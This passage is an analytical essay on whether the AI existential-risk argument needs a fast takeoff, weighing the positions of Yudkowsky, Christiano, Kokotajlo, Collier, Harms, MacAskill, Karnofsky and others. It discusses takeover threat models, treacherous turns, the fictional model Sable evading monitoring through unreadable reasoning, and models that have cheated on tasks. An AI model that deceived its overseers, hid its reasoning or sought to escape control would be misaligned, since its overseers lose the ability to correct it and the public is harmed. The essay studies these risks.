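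In his reply to *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky complained that it misdescribed his side. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth accelerating from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said he thought it most likely that growth would stay at about 5% a year and then everyone would fall over dead within seconds. He still expected a sudden ending, so only some proponents have stopped assuming a fast takeoff.

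*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out another weakness of the economic test, which is that it can classify steady AI progress as a fast takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accounts for 0.1 units of a world output of about 100, that its part quadruples every year, and that everything else stays flat. Halfway through the fifth year, AI accounts for 50 units and the total is 150, only 50% more than four years earlier. Over the next twelve months, the AI part grows to 200 and the total doubles to 300. The one-year doubling has begun before any four-year doubling is complete, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part kept quadrupling every year. The test measures how much warning there is in economic growth, which is related to how much warning AI researchers get but isn't the same thing.

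Christiano was not certain either. A tally in a later forum discussion listed him at 70% for a soft takeoff and 30% for a hard one, and listed Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, at 30% for soft and 70% for hard. With Christiano's odds, a good argument against a hard takeoff can remove at most the risk from that 30% chance. The remaining risk depends on how dangerous a soft takeoff would be.

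### Can one project still pull ahead?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a jump. He assumed Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one AI project could take over the world.

He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. A navy's best ships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a project needs shrinks to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that size. A company could also keep its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, so it could lengthen its lead without being more inventive than the rest of the world combined.

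Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leading project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the project has a three-year lead. Once progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give it a lead of less than four months.

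He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader also gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

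He wrote, "My original argument was wrong." When a reader suggested that the main claim survived, he agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. But he said his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to get that far ahead.

He allowed two exceptions. One company might be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years begins, which he thought would probably be enough. Or a company might take over a government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", perhaps after falling under the control of its own AIs. Christiano found it plausible that a major *country* could pull ahead and win a war easily. These possibilities are serious, but they depend on how concentrated research is and how weak governments are, so a proponent who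 relies on them needs a premise about politics in place of the one about AI.

### Was the jump ever part of the argument?

After the 2020 interview, Sammy Martin, who had already written about takeoff, gave Garfinkel a broader reply. He thought the premise of a discontinuity came from reading an abstract argument too literally. The argument is that an AI with at least human ability in every relevant skill could improve itself, so progress must be very fast by the time such an AI exists. This doesn't imply that progress becomes fast all at once, or inside one machine. An AI that helps a little with research will come before one that helps a lot, so the pace could rise steadily.

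According to Martin, the newer writers were adding detail to a vague older picture rather than discovering that it was false. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree that a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AI would rapidly improve itself. They disagree about whether the first superhuman AI will arrive in a world like that.

This is a fair account of what one can salvage from the classic argument, but it is less convincing as history. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that self-improvement would produce anything between a fizzle and a sudden takeoff, or "FOOM", because the returns to each improvement would have to be exactly right. So a critic who attributed a sudden takeoff to him was reading him correctly.

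Martin readily agreed that the old theses need extra assumptions before they imply catastrophe. Garfinkel largely agreed. Like Martin, he did not regard orthogonality or instrumental convergence as false, but he said they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, and that many presentations had treated them as if they nearly were. He went further on takeoff, saying that if the speed-up in growth turns out not to be sudden and localised, the classic argument contains a mistaken premise as well as leaving some out. Whether growth will ever become much faster is an open question in economics. When Yudkowsky debated FOOM with the economist Robin Hanson, both took much faster growth for granted and argued about how sudden, extreme and localised it would be.

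When asked what was left, Garfinkel suggested an "intuitive core". It would be bad to create AI systems that are more powerful than us and have goals that diverge from ours, because we couldn't stop them, and it may be hard to rule out subtle but important divergences. Fast progress isn't part of this core. But he wasn't sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument, and the difficult part is explaining *why* the divergences would be hard to prevent. Bostrom's explanation was largely that we would have no time and no second attempt.

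### Which steps survive gradual progress?

Giving up a fast takeoff weakens the premise of a decisive strategic advantage more than any other. Gradual progress can still produce such an advantage, but Kokotajlo's correction removes the best general reason to expect one, leaving only specific scenarios involving monopolies, governments and wars. Proponents can instead rely on the gap between AIs and people, which may become enormous even if no AI is far ahead of the others, as in Christiano's "What failure looks like". They then have to assume that the AIs won't keep one another in check for our benefit.

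Without a fast takeoff, people can rely on trial and error again, at least in part. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that with in-between systems people probably get more than one try, and could perhaps align a system about as powerful as themselves and use it to help align its successors. Christiano, as quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees that there will be a first try that has to succeed, but says people can learn from the failures before it.

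To argue that catastrophe is still likely, a proponent now has to explain why people would watch systems misbehave and not correct them. The same reader who summarised Adamczewski's essay suggested that early misalignment may be obvious but hard to fix, and that companies would keep selling the system because it may be "aligned enough" for the limited things it can do. The fault would then matter only once the system was more capable. This is plausible, since people put up with faulty software all the time, but it doesn't show that they would put up with worsening faults until it was too late. The reader expected humanity to cope, mostly because of a general faith in its ability to deal with problems.

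Only part of the treacherous turn argument depends on a fast takeoff. A weak AI has an incentive to behave well however quickly it will become strong. But in a slow takeoff the turn is less likely to surprise developers, because clumsy attempts at deception may come first and alert them to the danger. The turn could then succeed only if they responded superficially, for example by training the system until it no longer gets caught. That might make the system honest, or it might make it a better liar. The outcome depends on the training methods rather than the speed of takeoff, so a proponent who needs the system to become a better liar has added a premise.

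All of this depends on *how* gradual the progress is. Another of Adamczewski's readers was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but grew steadily less confident about faster ones. Suppose it takes two years to find a dangerous fault, understand it and get everyone to adopt the remedy. A takeoff on Davidson's timescale of about four years would leave time to do this twice, while the 18 months in Bostrom's model would be too short to do it once. Gradual progress that is fast enough would therefore limit trial and error much as a sudden jump would. It gives less support to the claim that someone could gain a decisive advantage, because their rivals would be progressing quickly too.

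The AI risk case doesn't need a takeoff of minutes to days or a discontinuity in AI progress. But someone who drops both assumptions and still thinks catastrophe is likely has to believe either that progress will be too fast for people to correct their mistakes, or that people would fail to correct them even with enough time.

### The return of self-improvement

For a while proponents talked less about recursive self-improvement, partly because ordinary training was producing large gains without any AI rewriting itself. The idea is now central to the dispute again. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world slowly because institutions adopt it slowly. The fullest reply is "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", by the AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo. The group expects AI to enter a self-improvement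 loop within two to ten years, and calls this its "key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no discontinuous moment at which self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project agrees and does not defend the older idea of a sudden jump, writing that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It borrows the Everest comparison to explain why the lack of a jump is little comfort. The two sides disagree about how fast progress will be and whether that speed matters.

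Narayanan and Kapoor think a fast takeoff matters less than one would expect. In their view, AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, and they deploy it slowly where errors could do serious harm. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could collect data from one round of driving to use in the next. This is close to Kelly's earlier complaint that thinking can't replace experiments. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades show only that current AI learns inefficiently from data, which may improve. It also argues that the most important early users will be the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and can use a new model for research at once.

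The answer about driving is good because it treats a supposed law of nature as a quantity that engineers can change. It is weaker against Naam's example of a chip factory, which somebody has to build however quickly the designer learns. The group concedes that industry presents more obstacles, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories. It says that AI will help to overcome them, but this assumes some of the capability that the obstacles might delay.

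AI became consequential well before any system could do everything a person can. This counts against the first half of the brain-in-a-box scenario, in which, as Garfinkel described it, AI hardly matters until a human-like system appears. To show how quickly AI spreads, AI Futures Project itself cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them write code. Measured capability has also mostly followed trends, though steep ones, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

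This is weaker evidence about the second jump, from human level upwards. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so by Christiano's test takeoff has not begun. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth followed by a sudden end, so ordinary growth now is consistent with his view too. Using AI in AI research, however extensively, leads to a self-sustaining explosion only if each improvement brings on the next at least as quickly. A record of steady progress can't show whether that will happen once machines do most of the work.

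Even some writers who reject the classic framing now start from the loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the view that everything depends on whether we can align AI, but predicts that machines able to replace human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months.

Kokotajlo's group has since shown how much it thinks speed matters. Its scenario *AI 2027* ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to a podcast episode, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade that people spend solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Adamczewski said a discontinuity would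 prevent roughly these things. The group expects the extra years to make the difference between catastrophe and a good outcome, so its version of the AI risk case still needs a rapid takeoff, though not a discontinuity.

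## Does the claim that we get only one chance bring the fast takeoff back?

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a stronger conclusion than Kokotajlo's group and say they assume less. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on a fast takeoff. The book relies instead on the claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. If that claim requires a jump in capability, the argument still depends on a fast takeoff.

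### What "one try" means

The book divides the development of AI into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, an AI or a group of AIs would succeed if it tried. All safe testing happens Before, but the methods being tested have to work After, when no one would be left to learn from a failed test.

The book's online supplement, which a reader quoted under the computer scientist Boaz Barak's *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. Even if he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because he didn't have one and the townspeople could still have beaten him up and taken the job away. Researchers might try to learn more about an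 AI by reading its mind or staging a fake opportunity to take over. The supplement answers that they could interpret the results only with a theory of how minds change as they become more powerful, and that this theory would first be properly tested when an AI had a real opportunity to take over.

This overlaps with the treacherous turn, but Bob needn't have been pretending. He may never have thought about what he would do with an army.

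The book also compares the problem to launching a space probe, as Steven Adler explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere until the craft is in it, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they hadn't anticipated everything it would meet there.

The claim that we get only one chance doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Whether AI takes one night or thirty years to become able to kill everyone, there is a first time, and a failure that kills everyone can't be followed by a second attempt. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition, once one grants that AI can reach that point. But we can't infer from it how likely the first try is to fail. A student pilot's first solo landing is also a first try at something that can kill, and nearly all students survive it, because landing with an instructor is good practice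 for landing alone.

### Collier's objection and Harms's answer

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the step from "one try" to "we will fail" depends on an unstated premise. According to the book, we will fail because we can't learn from our mistakes. Collier replied that this is true only if present AIs are so different from a superintelligence that we can learn nothing from studying them. She thinks we will have more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

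She found only two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction, and no defence of it. She also didn't think the premise was obvious. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. After reading an earlier version of the review, he told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

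Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that its argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Its authors deliberately wrote their takeover scenario so that the AI can't improve itself much until long after humanity has lost. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers detect too late for a second attempt. Earlier work would be relevant, he argued, because we already have spacecraft and a lot of useful knowledge, but we would still get only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

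Harms then tried to put Collier's argument in its strongest form, which was that people who fail repeatedly with weaker AIs might become skilled enough to succeed with dangerous ones, like a player who practises on easy enemies before facing the boss. He saw some truth in this and wanted the practice to last a long time, but he thought people would be failing at a related, probably easier task. An AI that tries to take over the world and fails may teach us something, but we still won't have worked with one strong enough to succeed.

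Harms is right about how to count tries, and Christiano, who expects gradual progress, counts them the same way. But the asteroid example doesn't show that having only one try means certain failure. If engineers had already deflected dozens of smaller asteroids, most people would be fairly hopeful about the big one. The book's conclusion that we will fail also requires the premise that practice won't carry over well enough, which is the premise Collier was attacking.

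### Is the book's own story gradual?

In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to use its own training to acquire skills, its thoughts drift into a new language, and the company's monitoring tools stop working. In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier objected that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape, and a plan for taking over the world in months.

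Another reader thought she had several details wrong. Galvanic's engineers had already built the model to reason in something other than human language, and earlier models had already thought about how to avoid retraining. Sable's new powers came from three technical advances in one generation. The reader thought three advances of similar size separated GPT-4 from GPT-5: training with tools, training to reason through hard problems, and training on data made by other AIs. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said the authors based the overnight run on the performance of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

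Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about the engineers' part, but said that Sable still develops a further way of thinking that its makers can't read. A third reader agreed that her point still held after the correction, because in the story a sudden rise in capability breaks the oversight. This reader also described two ways the story could have avoided relying on that rise. An ordinary update might scramble the model's reasoning without making it smarter, and the monitoring would still fail. Or the company might relax its guardrails for a safety test, and a model with information about the test might behave well until the company made the change permanent.

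Barak didn't believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. He agreed that problems can get worse with scale, but expected researchers to see this happening. Someone answered that many methods reportedly work on small models and fail on large ones, and that a model can look good under light optimisation and then start exploiting flaws in its objective when the optimisation gets stronger. Both patterns make a surprise more plausible, but researchers have learned about them from weak systems.

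The story shows that a takeover can happen without an intelligence explosion, but not that it can happen without a jump, since the company's safeguards hold one evening and have failed by the next morning. The jump may be no bigger than the ones AI companies already make between generations of models. Still, an argument meant to work under gradual progress needs a story in which the safeguards weaken over months, people can see them weakening, and the AI takes over anyway.

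### Certainty needs more than risk does

Collier conceded that her wording had been careless and inaccurate. She had tried in several drafts to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, and then "went with the most extreme formulation". The review now has "fast takeoff" in most of the places where Harms quotes her as writing "intelligence explosion".

She kept a narrower objection. She thought the book's case was "maybe plausible" without a radical discontinuity, but saw no argument that it was certain. Had the title said that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing us all, she would have agreed with it. She didn't claim that gradual progress would save us, only that there is a strong argument that it might, and an argument that we *might* survive is enough to refute the claim that we definitely won't. (She also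 doubts that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, which is a separate objection.)

Harms agreed that the book fails to show that we would certainly die. He said it may be easy to predict that a hostile superintelligence would crush us, but it is hard to know what alignment research will have achieved by the time someone builds one. Another reader defended the authors because they call the outcome obvious *unless we learn something surprising*, and don't claim a watertight proof. That defence doesn't resolve the difficulty, because years of work on steadily stronger AIs are a good way to learn surprising things.

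The difference between certainty and risk also matters for policy. If superintelligence built any time soon is sure to kill everyone, the only sensible course is to stop people from building it. If it is only quite likely to, one has to compare the dangers of different policies, as Collier pointed out. Lawfare's review called the book's thesis unproven for a related reason. It listed three questions the book hadn't settled, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

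### "Insufficient, not irrelevant"

The philosopher Will MacAskill also objected, in a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, that the book moves straight from current models to strong superintelligence and skips the period when people could put huge amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. He would ask whether humans, helped by AIs slightly below human level, can align or control the next AIs, whether all of them together can do the same for the ones after that, and so on. He thought AI might well go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years, which is fast but slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky had once entertained.

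Bensinger replied that the book considers present work insufficient, and that critics keep mistaking this for the view that it is irrelevant. He compared relying on gradual progress to trying to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests on the general while he can't seize power are a poor guide to what he will do once he can. Even if you could read his mind, caught him wondering whether a coup would work yet, and trained him to stop wondering, that training would still need to hold on the day when a coup would work.

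Bensinger expected humans and AIs that are not superhuman to make "basically" no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He argued that an AI too dim to notice that its preferences conflict with ours is probably too dim to do alignment research. In his view, a slow takeoff improves our chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

MacAskill answered that anyone who says the work people do now won't be enough has to explain how they can be so confident. The claim has to hold even if AIs near human level help with the work, and even if people gain extra time by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them. He still didn't see a case for that.

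The earlier arithmetic assumed a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, so near-certain catastrophe required gradual progress to be almost as deadly as a fast takeoff. Bensinger pointed out that the chance of a fast takeoff may be higher. Christiano said in 2022 that he might move to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he lost it. But even if the chance is 50% and every fast takeoff ends in catastrophe, a 90% overall risk requires an 80% chance of catastrophe under gradual progress. "Insufficient" therefore has to mean that years of practice with steadily stronger systems would fail at least four times in five.

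### Would people learn from the warnings?

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, the book's supplement tries to supply the missing argument. Its main example is OceanGate, the company that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with sensors and told its critics that they would warn it of problems. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made a few more deep dives without incident. In June 2023 the submersible imploded and killed everyone aboard. The supplement concludes that warnings don't help people who lack a theory for judging which readings are dangerous, and that AI researchers have no such theory.

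OceanGate is a good example of people ignoring a warning, but a weaker example of nobody being able to understand one. In 2018 its own director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wouldn't be enough, and the company fired him. The supplement itself says that experts guessed the technical problems in advance, so OceanGate could have listened to them. The case mostly supports the view that companies under pressure will carry on despite warnings, which is a claim about institutions and may turn out false for some of them. The supplement would answer that AI is worse off, since even after a disaster nobody could say what the AI had been thinking. That may be true now, but the dispute is about whether it will still be true after years of work on intermediate systems.

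The record with current models is mixed. One participant in the discussion under Harms's essay noted that o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated on tasks, and that the companies knew before release but couldn't fix the fault quickly enough. The participant thought the problem had since improved. Collier thought companies could have fixed most such failures if they had made it a priority. She said one could argue from the evidence so far that we have little to fear technically but will "manage to screw things up anyway" through ambition or laziness.

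Barak extended the story of Bob to make a similar point. In reality, he argued, there will be many Bobs, each more capable than the last and each with a real job. One will be an intern, a later one a manager, and another perhaps the mayor of an actual town. For the book to be right, they would all have to seem perfectly helpful until someone makes them dictators of the world, hiding their intentions successfully every time while still failing at other tasks. Barak found this very unlikely. If things end badly, he expects it will be because we "had many shots and missed them all".

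One reader replied to him that even if people catch and fix every scheme they can see, they may miss a single brief thought in which an AI decides not to consider taking over because it can't win yet. Their monitoring would then not be properly tested until the AI *could* win. A comment apparently by Yudkowsky made the general point: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." That is correct, but people often generalise successfully. As somebody answered, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. We can't settle by abstract argument whether alignment methods will generalise as well.

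The other reply was that people might respond to each failure by reducing the rate of visible misbehaviour and calling that progress. This doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or flawless deception, but it does require people to keep making the same kind of mistake, which is plausible though far from certain.

### Smooth progress can still be dangerous first

Jan Kulveit, who wrote the essay that proposed testing each new model for deception, made a related criticism of Yudkowsky in 2022. He picked out thirteen items in "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, in which a discontinuity was either the whole point or a large part of what made the problem hard and deadly. They include number 3, the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

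According to Kulveit, people who expect jumps divide AI systems into weak ones that won't kill you but can't help with alignment, and strong ones that could help but will kill you. Continuous progress would also produce systems in between, perhaps fairly general but bad at planning how to kill everyone. Kulveit added that people who assume a jump in one respect, such as generality, tend to assume jumps in others, such as the ability to deceive.

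He didn't think continuity makes AI safe, since people might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. AI companies also release separate models, so in practice continuity is a matter of degree, and what matters is how large the steps are. As a reader observed, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was plainly discrete.

According to one reply to Kulveit, even if AI progress is smooth, the in-between systems can save us only if AI becomes useful *before* it becomes dangerous. "Useful" here means able to carry out a pivotal act, a single action big enough to end the danger, such as stopping anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence.

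Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises by 10 points a year and AI becomes dangerous at 70. If it becomes useful at 60, people have a year in which to use it safely. If it becomes useful only at 80, they have to live with dangerous AI for a year before it can help them. Speed matters too, because at 40 points a year the safe period in the first case shrinks to three months.

The reply's challenge to optimists, to name an act that a safe AI could perform, is fair if their plan depends on such an act, but MacAskill's plan doesn't. Weaker AIs might help by finding flaws in an alignment method or checking another system's work, long before any of them could end the danger alone. If many small contributions add up, AIs become useful well below 60. Bensinger expects them not to add up because he thinks the underlying problem needs deep new understanding that weak AIs can't provide.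 So the reply shows that continuity doesn't guarantee a safe period, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Many checkpoints

Critics who reject the idea of a single try often say that people will have many chances to step in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as an argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, they write, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at each step. In Pinker's shorter version, the answer to a dangerous doomsday computer is "don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend not building it, though they don't expect people to hold back unless governments enforce it.

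Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack its way to weapons and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows easily from the definition of a superintelligence, but it assumes that the superintelligence already exists when people reach those checkpoints. In their summary of the AI risk case, AI becomes superintelligent through recursive self-improvement. If AI improves gradually instead, people may be deciding how much of the economy to automate, or whether AI should control weapons, while the systems are still weak enough to stop. Their objection is therefore much stronger if takeoff is fast than if it is slow.

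Swoboda and colleagues take the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build superintelligence, more seriously. To use it, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Both are doubtful. New abilities have surprised developers before, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but misleading results. Swoboda and colleagues also note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, and they expect competition to be harder to resist once AI is more profitable. This objection applies at any takeoff speed. But the labs were responding to a warning of future harm, and they might respond differently to an AI that had just done something terrible.

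The number of checkpoints matters less than whether people would miss them for the same reason. If people have a 50% chance of acting at each of five checkpoints, and the chances are independent, they miss all five only about 3% of the time. If one cause, such as a race between companies, determines whether they act, they miss all five about half the time. Gradual progress gives people more checkpoints but doesn't make the chances independent.

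Matthew Barnett went further in the discussion under Harms's essay and denied that there will be a decisive try. He compared AI to a technology for genetically engineering people. Engineered people might slowly become smarter and richer than everyone else and take over more and more of the important jobs, but nobody would ever build *the* superhuman. He likewise expects AIs to take on more control in waves, with developers fixing each generation's faults in the next.

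A reader replied that the point of no return might then pass unnoticed, long before any AI was in charge. The reader thought that little of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier. People in the same discussion were already citing damage to share prices as a cost of banning further development. Each year of gradual progress may teach people more about AI but also make it more expensive to stop developing it.

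### What survives gradual progress

The two weaker of the four conclusions hold even without a jump. Collier accepts that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high. MacAskill puts the risk at somewhere between 1% and 10%, calls it "enormously important", and wants governments to be able to slow an intelligence explosion. Barak, who expects plenty of warning, grants that AIs built into all our infrastructure could cause damage up to extinction if they all turned malicious at once. The one-try argument helps explain why these people worry, since some mistakes can't be undone even if we approach them slowly.

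The conclusion that catastrophe is likely requires another premise, either that alignment methods that work on weaker AIs mostly fail on the first AI that could take over, or that people see the warnings and carry on anyway. There is some evidence for each, but not yet enough to convince someone who began undecided that catastrophe is more likely than not.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that disaster is nearly certain, which requires either a sudden leap in AI capability or another premise that is equally hard to establish. A sudden leap would explain why practice on weaker systems was nearly useless. Without one, they have to show that years of practice, with AI help and many chances to intervene, would almost always fall short. Their analogies with alchemists, submersibles and space probes show that such efforts could fail, but not that they would fail nine times in ten.

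## Does the case need unlimited intelligence?

Collier doubts that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world. That doubt applies at any speed of takeoff, because an AI that arrives gradually still has to be able to defeat people. In the classic argument, it can defeat us because it is a superintelligence, much better than us at practically everything. Kelly attacked the stronger claim that intelligence can grow without limit.

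### Would a ceiling protect us?

In the version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, Kelly argues that minds can't be ranked on a single scale with ours near the top. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He expects AIs to exceed us in many respects, but thinks no single AI will do everything better, because design involves trade-offs. He compares AIs to industrial machines, which as a group outdo any human body, though no one machine can do everything an average person can.

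If Kelly is right, "smarter than humans" has no exact meaning and Bostrom's superintelligence may never exist. But industrial machines took over most heavy labour even though no single machine could do all of it. Similarly, an AI that is hopeless at some things could still be better than us at hacking and biology. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an academic paper that also rejects a single scale of intelligence, argues that a capable system's silly mistakes don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant IQ score doesn't show broad ability. Kelly's objection therefore makes AI harder to rank, but it gives us no more reason to dismiss the risk.

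Kelly's claim that every dimension of intelligence is finite is probably true, but it does even less to show that we are safe. His examples of how varied finite minds could be include one like a human mind but faster, one made of millions of dumb minds acting in concert, and one that can clone itself exactly many times, "but no greater". Any of these could be dangerous if it were hostile. Kelly puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero and wants engineers to make AI friendly, though he thinks the risk is too remote to guide policy.

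Chollet objected that intelligence is tied to its situation. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes. He inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, put in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. If so, a bigger brain is of little use without better surroundings, and no machine will gain enormous power just by thinking in a sealed room. The objection applies less to an AI that companies have connected to the internet and put to work in laboratories, because its surroundings are as rich as ours.

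Yudkowsky replied that this kind of argument relies on treating anything bounded as harmless. A supernova's heat is finite, but fire-resistant clothing wouldn't protect anyone from it. A limit on intelligence would therefore protect people only if it were close to the human level, and he saw no reason to think it is. He also asked why Chollet's arguments wouldn't prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since people have walked on the Moon and even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

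Chollet had also argued that people with extreme IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. Human brains all share roughly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what another design could do. His best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. Even the most gifted person could not have worked out that much about the game alone.

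These replies show that a limit on intelligence wouldn't by itself make us safe. They don't show where the limit is, and Yudkowsky said he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play it any number of times. Nobody can simulate a human body that well. *The Problem* adds that scaling up an AI is easier than widening the human birth canal, which is a reason to doubt that AI will stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

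Bostrom's argument, then, does not need the premise of unlimited intelligence. It would be hard to make without the claim that AI could greatly exceed us, though some later versions of the argument try to do without that claim as well.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supposes that AIs never become much more capable than people and that each can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. He argues that they could still defeat us, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, because there could be so many of them.

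His estimate relies on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 of them per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same computing would buy:

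10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to make themselves cheaper to run, so there might soon be billions of them.

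An error in either figure changes the answer in proportion. If a copy takes ten times as much computing to run, which was roughly Cotra's central estimate, there are 30 million copies instead of 300 million. (Karnofsky says that using her central assumptions throughout would give more copies, because training would take more computing too.) Even 30 million skilled workers would outnumber any army, so the argument can still hold if the figures are quite far off.

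The calculation shows how many copies could run, not how many would be useful. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response on the EA Forum, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of radically new workers arriving within about a year, and whether there would be suitable work for them outside certain sectors. It still calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and suggests that the conclusion doesn't require so many workers. Karnofsky called the danger a "population explosion" in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

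### Prepotent AI

The argument can also assume less by defining dangerous AI by what it does. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. People might still be able to steer it. Their term "AI system" covers any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate.

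Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because an AI may be a threat with only some of the abilities in Bostrom's definition, and they name several that might be enough. They also think his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable assume that it is something like a rational agent, which they would rather not assume.

The most persuasive example is fast replication. A virus can kill a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more viruses, without being more intelligent than the animal. It only has to get past the immune system. An AI that copied itself and used up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene would likewise need to be better than us at only a few things.

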